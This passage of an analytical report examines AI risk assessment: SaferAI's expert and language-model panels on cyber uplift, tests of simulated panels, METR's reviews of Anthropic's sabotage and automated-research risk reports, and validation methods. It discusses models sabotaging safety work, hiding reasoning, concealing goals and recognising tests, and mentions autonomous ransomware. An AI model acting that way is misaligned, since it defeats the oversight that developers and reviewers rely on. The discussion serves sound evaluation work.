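SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part. They considered one scenario, in which a criminal group steals and locks a small company's data and demands a ransom. There were ten risk factors and five tasks, so each expert had to provide 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues say that a single model can take up to a month of part-time work.

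The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their estimates of the number of attackers and the amount of damage diverged more as the imagined AI system became more capable, while the spread in their probability estimates stayed about the same. Some of this difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

The simulated totals also had a long upper tail. The mean increase in risk was above the middle half of the results, which can happen when a few experts give very high figures. If eight experts expect damage to triple and a ninth expects it to rise a hundredfold, the mean is almost 14 times the baseline, and reporting only the mean would hide that eight of the nine expect a much smaller increase.

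Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation varied across experts from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Murray and colleagues warn that this correlation does not measure accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. The test would also count against the most useful kind of critic, one with good reason to be confident about a point the others have missed.

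Discussion did bring the experts closer to agreement. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) analysed their worksheets and found that a measure of disagreement fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. But across both rounds, only 0.6% of the written reasons mentioned the group's average or its feedback, and the experts left 13% of the spaces for reasons blank. The record therefore rarely shows whether an expert moved because of a good argument or merely to fit in.

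### Uplift across the nine models

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, instead of a human panel. It instructed the model to answer as five different security specialists and asked one human expert to look for implausible results.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the total risk above the baseline. The largest increase was in the model of the amateur who diverts invoice payments. An AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised the estimates further and generally widened their ranges. No single factor explained the uplift across the models, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

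The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the estimated reduction came from the shape of the ranges. For example, if the baseline for damage runs from $100,000 to $3 million, with a most likely value of $200,000, the PERT mean is $650,000. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $250,000 but gives a range of only $100,000 to $500,000, the mean drops to about $267,000. The estimated risk then falls by more than half even though the best guess rose. Murray and colleagues found this pattern when they examined the unexpected results. This is a clear case of construct-irrelevant variance, and they could trace it because they had kept every range.

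### What a benchmark score says about an attack

Apart from the experts' general knowledge, these models' only information about a particular AI system is its scores on two benchmarks. In Kane's terms, the weak inference is extrapolation from solving test tasks to helping real attackers. In its reply to comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its approach. Some experts had told the team that a benchmark task had little to do with the step they were asked to estimate.

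Deception is the clearest example. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can write a convincing message, yet SaferAI had to use them for scenarios that depend on such a message. The insurer Resilience traced 85.3% of its incurred losses in the first half of 2026 to people who believed a voice, message or request that looked legitimate (*2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report*, 2026).

Even a relevant score can be ambiguous. SaferAI used a BountyBench score of 12.5% to represent the best AI of 2025. According to the benchmark results that Lorenz and Fritz reproduce, the same system found 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 47.5% and repaired 90%. An attacker who learns about a flaw from someone else needs help exploiting it, not finding it, so the 47.5% score might be the better indicator for some steps.

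The method also assumes that an AI system that solves one task can solve all the easier ones. SaferAI orders the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, but a tedious task can take a long time without being difficult, and AI systems do not always solve tasks in that order.

In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to succeed at one step with an AI system that could solve a given Cybench task. The baseline was 25%. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Both panels answered the same question about the same tasks, so much of the difference probably comes from who was on each panel.

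SaferAI also assumes that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities, which overstates the risk if safeguards work. It follows Barnett and Thiergart in assuming that elicitation is adequate, which understates the risk if it is not. The network does not currently include the chance of weak elicitation. Murray and colleagues expect that, if included, it would matter more than any other parameter because it would affect every model at once.

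SaferAI argues that the alternatives to using benchmark tasks are worse. An experiment that compares attackers with and without AI would measure uplift more directly, but nobody can run one with a government's best hackers or with AI systems that do not exist yet. A scale of benchmark tasks at least lets experts estimate the effect of future AI abilities.

### Whether the benchmarks can still serve

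That advantage lasts only while the scale extends beyond what AI can already do. SaferAI's own criteria require benchmarks that the best systems have not yet mastered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks when the team ran its risk models in 2025, but AI systems have improved greatly since.

Scores on Cybench were already rising quickly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had solved only 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024. Resilience reports that in the first half of 2026, security researchers documented the first ransomware operation to run from start to finish without human control and the first AI model to breach a live computer system on its own. Many of Cybench's tasks are probably too easy for an AI system that can carry out a whole attack, although such an attack may also succeed because the target was poorly defended.

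SaferAI's risk models assign the same risk to all AI systems that can solve the hardest tasks SaferAI selected, however much those systems differ in a real attack. The commenter who preferred direct questions also doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the potential impact of newer AI models such as Mythos Preview. The two benchmarks could still distinguish between weaker systems, including the freely available ones that criminals can modify.

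SaferAI has said it is working on adding incident records, analysis of what AI systems do during tests, and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. It does not seem to have published revised models by December 2026, and in September Jackson and colleagues still described Cybench and BountyBench as the main indicators. A cyber range resembles a real attack more closely than a puzzle does, but experts would still have to judge what success on it means for a factor such as the number of criminal groups.

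### Panels made of language models

If the indicators have to change every year or so, each change will require thousands of new estimates. Simulated experts would make that feasible, provided their estimates are good enough.

SaferAI compared the human and language-model panels on the one scenario they shared. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound because the formula multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, so halving all three estimates cuts the total to an eighth. The human panel's estimate of total uplift was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, SaferAI's published figures for them are far lower than human experts would have given.

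Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. (Fritz had also contributed to SaferAI's cyber models.) They first showed panels of five simulated experts how several AI systems had scored on a benchmark, then asked them to estimate a score that the researchers had withheld. Besides SaferAI's two benchmarks, they used CyberGym, which tests whether AI can reproduce known software flaws. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores (r), with the average error in percentage points in brackets.

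| Model behind the panel | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.97 (5.7) | 0.97 (4.5) | 0.91 (5.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 (6.1) | 0.98 (4.9) | 0.93 (4.9) |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 (6.3) | 0.97 (4.2) | 0.94 (5.0) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.96 (5.9) | 0.98 (4.0) | 0.92 (5.8) |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.94 (7.3) | 0.74 (10.8) | 0.86 (6.0) |

Predicting the average of the other systems gave errors of 12.3, 20.0 and 16.7 points. Memory does not explain the panels' success, because when the researchers asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to recall the Cybench scores without any evidence, their errors were about three to four times as large as the panels'. The panels also needed the AI systems' names. When the researchers removed them, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22.

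The BountyBench figures somewhat overstate the panels' accuracy, because AI repairs flaws much more easily than it finds them, and knowing this raises a panel's correlation. Within each type of task, the correlation averaged 0.71. The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow to trust, since they contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

More importantly, predicting one benchmark score from others is not the task that a risk model needs done. The difficult judgement is what a score means for attacks in the world, and there the only available comparison is with human opinion. On the earlier SaferAI study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8, both less than the 16.6 points between the two human panels. On the ransomware scenario, the panels again agreed fairly well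 about probabilities but not about numbers of attacks. These are the second-round medians for an AI system that can solve the hardest task:

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two language models' estimates of the number of attacks differ by a factor of about 19, and their written reasons do not explain the gap. Both panels named the same limits on growth, such as police action and a saturated market, equally often, but derived very different numbers from them. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 written reasons from all the panels by the kinds of argument they contained. After they controlled for the panel and the question, the arguments accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in estimated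 uplift. An assessor can evidently give reasons without revealing the assumption that determines the answer.

The researchers also repeated a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. For 2050 under high warming, the language models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two language models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. When the researchers added observations made after 2018, GPT-5.1's median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Those observations covered only a few years, in which each ice sheet had stayed within about 0.2 millimetres of its earlier trend. The panel therefore responds to new evidence, but so little evidence probably does not justify a 20% cut in an estimate for 2300.

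### When critique removed the right answer

For one question in the ransomware study, SaferAI wanted estimates of how AI would change the amount paid. The worksheet listed 30% as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as their average payment. The human experts started from $550,000, as did one of the five simulated experts in each language model's panel. The other four started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000.

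A mediator, also a language model, then summarised the first round and mentioned that one expert's estimate was much higher than the others. In the Claude Opus 4.1 panel, the simulated expert with the intended reading cut its figure from $575,000 to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier, which removed the intended reading from the panel. In the GPT-5.1 panel, its counterpart kept its figure and correctly suggested that the others had factored in the chance of payment.

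Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' intermediate reasoning. After they reworded the question and ran it again, every estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000. Repeating the whole ransomware study cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, less than it would cost to reconvene nine human experts to check whether a sentence had misled them.

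### Whether simulated experts are independent critics

Five simulated experts are far from five separate opinions, because their estimates depend more on the underlying language model than on the profession each is assigned. In the ransomware study, experts with different professional backgrounds but the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and mediation reduced this to 0.5. Experts with the same background but different models differed by 4.8 points before mediation and 4.4 after.

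Shared errors limit the benefit of adding experts to a panel. If the errors of any two simulated experts are correlated at 0.9, a panel of five is about as informative as 1.09 independent experts, and a panel of a thousand is about as informative as 1.11. Using several language models should help more, though developers train them on much of the same text. If that text contains a common mistake about how criminals behave, all the models may repeat it, and their agreement would then be weak convergent evidence. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend looking at disagreement in the first round and between different models, rather than at the narrow spread that remains at the end.

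SaferAI's models are also circular in places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the Cybench score that represents the best AI of 2025, and it also estimated what that score meant for eight of the nine scenarios. A language model also helped rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty. If such a model misjudges what makes an attack hard, the mistake could affect both the scale and the estimates based on it, and comparing simulated experts would not reveal the mistake.

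SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates than humans, but those based on Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones for the number of attacks, so the evidence so far does not suggest that language models always produce lower estimates of AI risk than humans do. The choice of model is a source of construct-irrelevant variance that a developer could exploit. Choosing between GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 after seeing both results could change the estimated number of attacks by a factor of 19. Naming the models in advance and publishing all the results would make such selection harder.

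Simulated panels are better suited to testing how an estimate depends on its wording, evidence and assumptions than to providing independent criticism. For a few dollars, a critic can change one premise and see how the estimate changes. But neither study tested whether a language model would identify a route to harm that the risk model left out, because people had specified every quantity beforehand.

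## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders need to see the evidence behind a developer's risk estimate to criticise it properly. METR, a testing organisation, has had unusual access at Anthropic. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published reviews of three of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR found weak arguments in all three, but agreed each time that the risk was "very low". Neither organisation seems to have defined "very low" as a probability.

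### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this sabotage risk was very low but not completely negligible. Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) described six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people.

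The pilot report covers nine risk pathways. In one, the model deliberately does poor work on safety research. In others, it plants flaws in code, corrupts the training data of later models or skews decisions inside a government. For each pathway, Bowman and colleagues listed the factors that reduce the risk and judged how strong they were. They also relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

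Because these claims support all nine pathways, an error in them could make every pathway riskier at once. Suppose each pathway has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe if the claims are true and a 1 in 100 chance if they are false. If there is a 5% chance that they are false, the total is about 0.5%:

9 × (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01) = 0.0054

About 84% of that total comes from the possibility that the claims are false, so a reviewer with limited time should start with them.

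Anthropic published METR's review alongside an internal review by two Anthropic researchers. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to draw up such lists themselves, but METR wrote this one, so Anthropic could not leave out awkward assumptions.

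In its first answer to the checklist, Anthropic mistakenly said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model trained on how its reasoning looks may learn to produce reasoning that looks better than it is. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report, which improved the evidence behind the risk estimate, whether or not the estimate itself changed.

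METR agreed with the overall conclusion but thought Anthropic was too confident about some claims. METR noted that a model might have bad aims without writing about them, or might behave better because it recognises a test. It still considered significant sabotage unlikely, given Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

| METR's objection | Assumption it attacked | Anthropic's change | Recorded change in risk level |
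|---|---|---|---|
| Training may have affected the model's written reasoning | The pressure on that reasoning was negligible | Investigated and revised parts of the report | None |
| A model could have bad aims without writing about them | Such aims would show in its reasoning | None that settled the objection | None |
| A model could recognise tests | Good behaviour in tests carries over to real use | None that settled the objection | None |
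| Anthropic did not explain how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage | They were too complex for the model | None that settled the objection | None |

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR also asked Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently, which is a request for a sensitivity analysis. When the conclusion is a word rather than a number, such an analysis can only show whether the word would change.

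### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible". METR sent Anthropic a draft of its criticisms on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version, so readers can see what the exchange changed.

| METR's objection | Assumption it attacked | Anthropic's change | Recorded change in risk level |
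|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goals could come from any stage of training | They would come mainly from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour | Revised the report, and METR dropped the objection | None |
| Anthropic did not say clearly which abilities sabotage requires | The model falls short of them | Revised the report, and METR dropped the objection | None |
| The model could recognise artificial tests | The tests would reveal dangerous goals | None that settled the objection | None |
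| A small staff survey might miss dangerous abilities | Employees would notice them | None that settled the objection | None |
| Another AI developer might use Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards | Sabotage at other developers is unlikely | None that settled the objection | None |

The pilot report had stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale. The last objection in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is that the new report's list of such conditions leaves this one out. The omission was easier to notice because Anthropic had published the earlier list.

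Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. A reviewer who only checked whether each correction raised or lowered the estimated risk would have missed the second inference.

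In its review of the revised version, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous goals. It remained "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals from the tests. Both reviews nonetheless accept the overall risk rating of very low but not negligible.

METR could accept the rating partly because people had already used the model for weeks without anyone discovering major incidents or dramatic new abilities. Catastrophes are so rare that a few weeks without one is almost no evidence about their likelihood, but lesser incidents should be more frequent, so their absence is some evidence. Anthropic could not have used this evidence to decide whether to release the model, because it came from use after the release.

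### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers several kinds of catastrophic risk. METR reviewed the section on automated research and development, which concerns AI that could do the work of scientists and so speed up the development of dangerous technology, including AI itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had reached the top of most of its tests for this ability. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

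Three employees originally answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's March reviews repeated an earlier account in which all five had changed their answers. METR learned only during the later review that one of them had never directly answered the question.

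Anthropic had followed up only on answers that implied more risk. If some employees had misread the question in a way that made their answers imply less risk, nobody would have found out. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure in them, but a neutral check would also have included some of the reassuring answers.

The sample was also small. If the 15 employees who answered were a random sample of staff, and 18% of all staff thought the model met the threshold, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that none of the 15 thought so.

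METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a more basic problem, which is that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Suppose a model able to replace researchers would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk would be about 1 in 200 if every employee privately put the chance of such a model at 49%, and 1 in 100,000 if they all put it at 0.1%, but they would have chosen the same answer in both cases. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, which would have capped the risk in this example at 1 in 10,000 if everyone chose it.

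| METR's objection | Assumption it attacked | Anthropic's change | Recorded change in risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary counted a missing answer as a no | All 16 employees had rejected the claim | METR expected a correction | None |
| The summary omitted the word "modest" | Employees had ruled out replacement even with larger improvements | METR expected Anthropic to add the word | None |
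| The lowest option ran up to 50% | "Unlikely" answers support a very low risk | None expected | None |
| AI could greatly speed up research while people still set its direction | Only full automation is dangerous | None expected | None |
| AI might automate other dangerous fields first | AI research gives the earliest warning | None expected | None |

METR expected corrections to how Anthropic described the survey. Answering the objections relevant to the size of the risk would have required a new survey or a better argument.

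METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a key field. METR's agreement is therefore convergent evidence that the risk was low, but it doesn't support Anthropic's reasoning. This is hard to see from METR's grading, which calls an issue critical only if it makes METR reject the conclusion. The review lists no critical issues, although METR said that some would have been critical without the outside evidence.

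### What the August report put into numbers

Anthropic published its next full risk report in August 2026. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and its own increased uncertainty, but maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low".

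The February rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also turned out to be too low. For about eleven months, Anthropic had failed to run its bioweapon filters on outside contractors' conversations. The Next Web put the number of conversations at 133 million (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic retroactively raised the February rating from "very low" to "low". METR had not reviewed that section, and might not have found the gap if it had, since Anthropic itself believed the filters were running.

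The problem that METR had helped to uncover in 2025 also came back. METR's question had led to a correction in one report, but Anthropic had not fixed the process that produced the mistake. Anthropic later disclosed that errors had let the written reasoning of several models influence their training, including in about 5% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. It had believed that almost all such errors were gone before it found more.

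For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic did give numbers. Mowshowitz reports these ranges for each well-resourced group that might try to develop one:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The group attempts it | 1% | 10% |
| It succeeds, given an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade, given success | 5% | 20% |
| Product | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

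The overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times the products in the table, which would be consistent with ten such groups, though Mowshowitz asks how many groups Anthropic had in mind. He also thinks the estimated chance of an attempt is too low for large states that expect to succeed, and the estimated chance of a release is too low given past accidents. He could not have made such specific objections to a rating of "low".

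Anthropic rated the biological risk as low but not negligible. If that rating and the numerical range describe the same risk, "low" can mean anything up to 2% per decade. If the range also includes attacks that Anthropic's models did not contribute to, the rating still has no corresponding number.

For automated research, Anthropic said it had no consensus on a likelihood. It is also unclear whether the verbal rating changed. METR described February's conclusion as "very low", but the section also called the risk "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the rating stayed at "low", but with less confidence than before.

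### How far apart two readers of "very low" can be

People often treat "low" and "very low" as interchangeable. METR's review of the pilot report calls the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) changed the rating for Opus 4.6 from "very low" to "low, but not negligible". If the two ratings differ by a factor of ten, each substitution unintentionally changed the claimed risk tenfold.

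The August report shows how such differences can multiply. It breaks misalignment risk down into the chance that a problem exists, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. Most of these inputs are expressed in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe hidden misalignment across many situations, and "somewhat likely" that people would prevent the resulting harm. A developer and a reviewer could both accept these statements but assign different probabilities to them, as in the following invented example.

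| | Developer | Reviewer | Reviewer divided by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misalignment exists ("very unlikely") | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| Nobody prevents the harm, given that it exists (prevention is "somewhat likely") | 25% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Product | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 44 | 90 |

The developer and the reviewer would both accept the same sentence even though their estimates differ by a factor of 90. If they had used the likelihood bands of the PRA for AI framework, the developer would have chosen LL-5 and the reviewer LL-7. That difference would have given them a reason to compare their steps, and they would have found that nearly all of the gap came from the meaning of "very unlikely". Agreement between METR and Anthropic on a word is therefore much weaker convergent evidence than agreement on a band.

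Rating risk in words can also hide the effect of criticism. If "very low" means anything below 1 in 100, an objection could raise an estimate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 without changing the rating, while a smaller rise, from 1 in 110 to 1 in 90, would change it. METR's objections had no recorded effect on the rating, but some may have changed what Anthropic's staff believed. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic again rated the risk in words, as very low but higher than for earlier models, and readers could not tell how much higher.

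### When a number would be worse

Anthropic had good reason not to publish a single probability for automated research. Suppose half its staff had put the risk at 5% and the other half at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average would be 2.5% and the geometric mean about 0.07%. No one on the staff would believe either figure, and choosing between them would be as arbitrary as the Reactor Safety Study's choice about its control rods. Reporting the disagreement would describe what the staff knew more accurately.

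Assigning probabilities could also distort the argument. Bowman and colleagues built their case from many small claims, such as how hard a particular kind of sabotage would be for a model. Giving each claim a probability and multiplying them would risk the multi-stage fallacy, and might lead critics to focus on the arithmetic instead of looking for missing pathways. METR's most useful criticisms were about what the evidence showed and what Anthropic had left out, and METR could make them without any probabilities.

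These are reasons not to give every step a precise figure, but they don't apply to defining the words in the conclusion. Anthropic could say, for example, that "very low" means less than 1 in 1,000 per year, or that its staff's estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 5%. A wide range would look less reassuring than "very low", but it would show regulators how high the risk might be and critics where to begin.

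### Access and independence

METR depended on Anthropic for most of the evidence it could not collect itself. In 2025, METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers to its assumption checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and also let METR contact other staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

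METR saw the five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public Opus 4.6 report and said they had little influence on its conclusions. It agreed that publishing them would have downsides for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them. For the pilot report, METR had asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about the differences between models, and Anthropic added details to the public version. Readers have to rely on METR's account of what remains redacted, which is better than relying only on Anthropic's.

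Anthropic's power over the reviews themselves is more troubling. A nondisclosure agreement let it check each review for confidential information before publication. In 2026 it could also veto publication. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto might have attracted attention. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR reports making only one change, rewording a minor point that revealed too much about training. But if developers can suppress reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the suppressed ones. METR says it wants to limit this power to redactions.

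Unlike the Lewis group, which included known critics of the Reactor Safety Study, METR's reviewers included no appointed opponents, and Anthropic could decide which objections to act on.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the company's management, can now demand an outside review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz and The Next Web, it had not done so for the August report. A METR staff member tested part of Anthropic's monitoring and found new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The report also contains a review by Claude, which raised some concerns. But Anthropic trains Claude and may pass on its own mistaken assumptions, so Claude's review is no substitute for one by a reviewer whom the Trust selects and the company cannot veto.

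## Testing a risk model before the harm has happened

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, but it had no record of catastrophes to compare with a rating of "very low". Jackson and colleagues report that the 22 experts at their workshop discussed the same problem for risk models in general. Showing that a risk model is valid requires comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and few people have documented the near misses that might take their place.

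The participants did not resolve this dilemma, but they proposed partial tests that can catch some errors in a risk model. These tests do not show that the model's final figure is right. Jackson and colleagues add that a risk model has to give decision makers enough information to choose reasonably under uncertainty, which does not require predicting the future perfectly.

### Changing the inputs

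The simplest of these tests is a sensitivity analysis. Suppose a risk model estimates the yearly number of successful attacks on a power grid by multiplying three inputs. With the assessors' best guesses, the result is 2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01, or one attack per century. The last two columns of the table show the result when one input takes its lowest or highest plausible value and the others stay at their best guesses.

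| Input | Low | Best guess | High | Result at low | Result at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt an attack each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Chance that AI gives a group useful help | 40% | 50% | 60% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds with that help | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Varying all three inputs between their extremes moves the result from 0.0004 to 0.18, a factor of 450. If the first two inputs were known exactly, the result would still be uncertain by a factor of 100. If the third were known exactly, that would fall to 4.5. The assessors should therefore focus on the third input, the utility's defences, and a critic can ignore the difference between two groups and three.

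Jackson and colleagues say that an error in an input may matter less if the result hardly responds to that input, but this holds only within the range of values the assessors tried. If cheap AI assistance could bring in 200 groups, the first input would matter as much as the third, and the analysis would have wrongly classed errors in it as harmless. A sensitivity analysis also cannot vary an input that the risk model lacks, such as the chance that someone steals the AI system.

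Changing one input at a time also misses connections between inputs. A model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs of inputs, and a model with 10 has 45. Most current risk models treat every pair as independent. Estimating each connection would add uncertain numbers, sometimes enough to outweigh the benefit of including the connections. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to use risk models with few inputs.

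### Whether the same inputs stay important

The workshop also proposed checking whether the inputs rank the same in importance when different experts supply the estimates. One measure of importance is the Shapley value, an input's share of a change in the result. To calculate it, an analyst changes the inputs one after another, records how much each one changes the result, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that the shares add up to the whole change and that an input that never makes a difference gets zero.

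In this invented example, two panels estimate how AI will affect attacks on small companies.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, without and with AI | 10 and 20 | 10 and 40 |
| Chance of success, without and with AI | 1% and 3% | 1% and 1.5% |
| Successful attacks per year, without and with AI | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.6 |
| Shapley value of the extra attempts | 0.2 | 0.375 |
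| Shapley value of the higher success rate | 0.3 | 0.125 |

For Panel 1, the extra attempts add 0.1 successful attacks a year if they are counted before the rise in the success rate and 0.3 if they are counted after it, for an average of 0.2. Both panels expect a total of 0.6 successful attacks a year, but the match is a coincidence, because they rank the two factors in opposite orders. Panel 1 thinks AI will mainly make attackers more skilful, whereas Panel 2 thinks it will mainly lead them to make more attempts.

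A stable order is weaker evidence than an unstable one. Jackson and colleagues claim only that a stable order would show that the risk model is internally coherent.

### Testing one component

Researchers can sometimes test part of a risk model against evidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to measure uplift, for example by giving some novice hackers an AI system and setting everyone the same challenge. Suppose a risk model implies that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step from 20% to 40%, but in a trial of that step, 20 of 100 novices succeed without AI and 25 of 100 succeed with it. The measured gain is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 17, so the model's gain of 20 points looks too high.

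Jackson and colleagues envisage comparing such results with the risk model's estimate before adding the results to the model. The order matters because an assessor who has already used a trial to set the gain to 5 points can no longer use that trial to test the model. A trial of one step also does not test the other steps or how the steps combine.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) applies several partial tests to a risk model for insuring AI agents, for which no claims data exist yet. Experts reviewed 300 of the labels that describe what the agents did and left 295 unchanged. This was a fairly easy test, since people may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. The researchers also used 10,037 past incidents to check which kinds of loss the risk model covers, and repeated their comparison of insurance policies 500 times with altered labels. They call the repeated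 comparison a sensitivity analysis and say it does not yield final insurance rates.

### Backtesting on past incidents

To backtest a risk model, assessors apply it to an earlier period and compare the result with what happened. This works best for common harms such as online fraud, but even there the records are poor. If a model implies 100 attacks in a year and the records list 40, the model could be right, with victims reporting 40% of attacks, or 2.5 times too high, with victims reporting all of them. Workshop participants said sources differ widely, especially about how much damage an incident caused.

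Records also seldom show what AI contributed. Public lists of software vulnerabilities typically omit it even when other sources have confirmed it. Researchers also need a baseline of attacks made without AI to estimate uplift, and such attacks will become harder to observe as more attackers use AI routinely. Jackson and colleagues think trials with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure uplift.

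Assessors should also build the risk model without some of the incidents, so that they can test it on those. SaferAI, for example, used incident data to set its baselines, so agreement with the same data would prove little. Language models used as simulated experts have a similar problem, because they may have been trained on text about the outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* checks each claim in a language model's stated reasons for information from after the forecast date. It then weights each claim by its Shapley value, which measures how much the claim contributed to the forecast, since a leak does more harm if it changed the forecast.

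Even a successful backtest would mostly test the model on ordinary incidents. A risk model that correctly predicts losses from fraud could still be badly wrong about an attack that shuts down a power grid, because the attackers, targets and defences are different.

### Agreement on what to do

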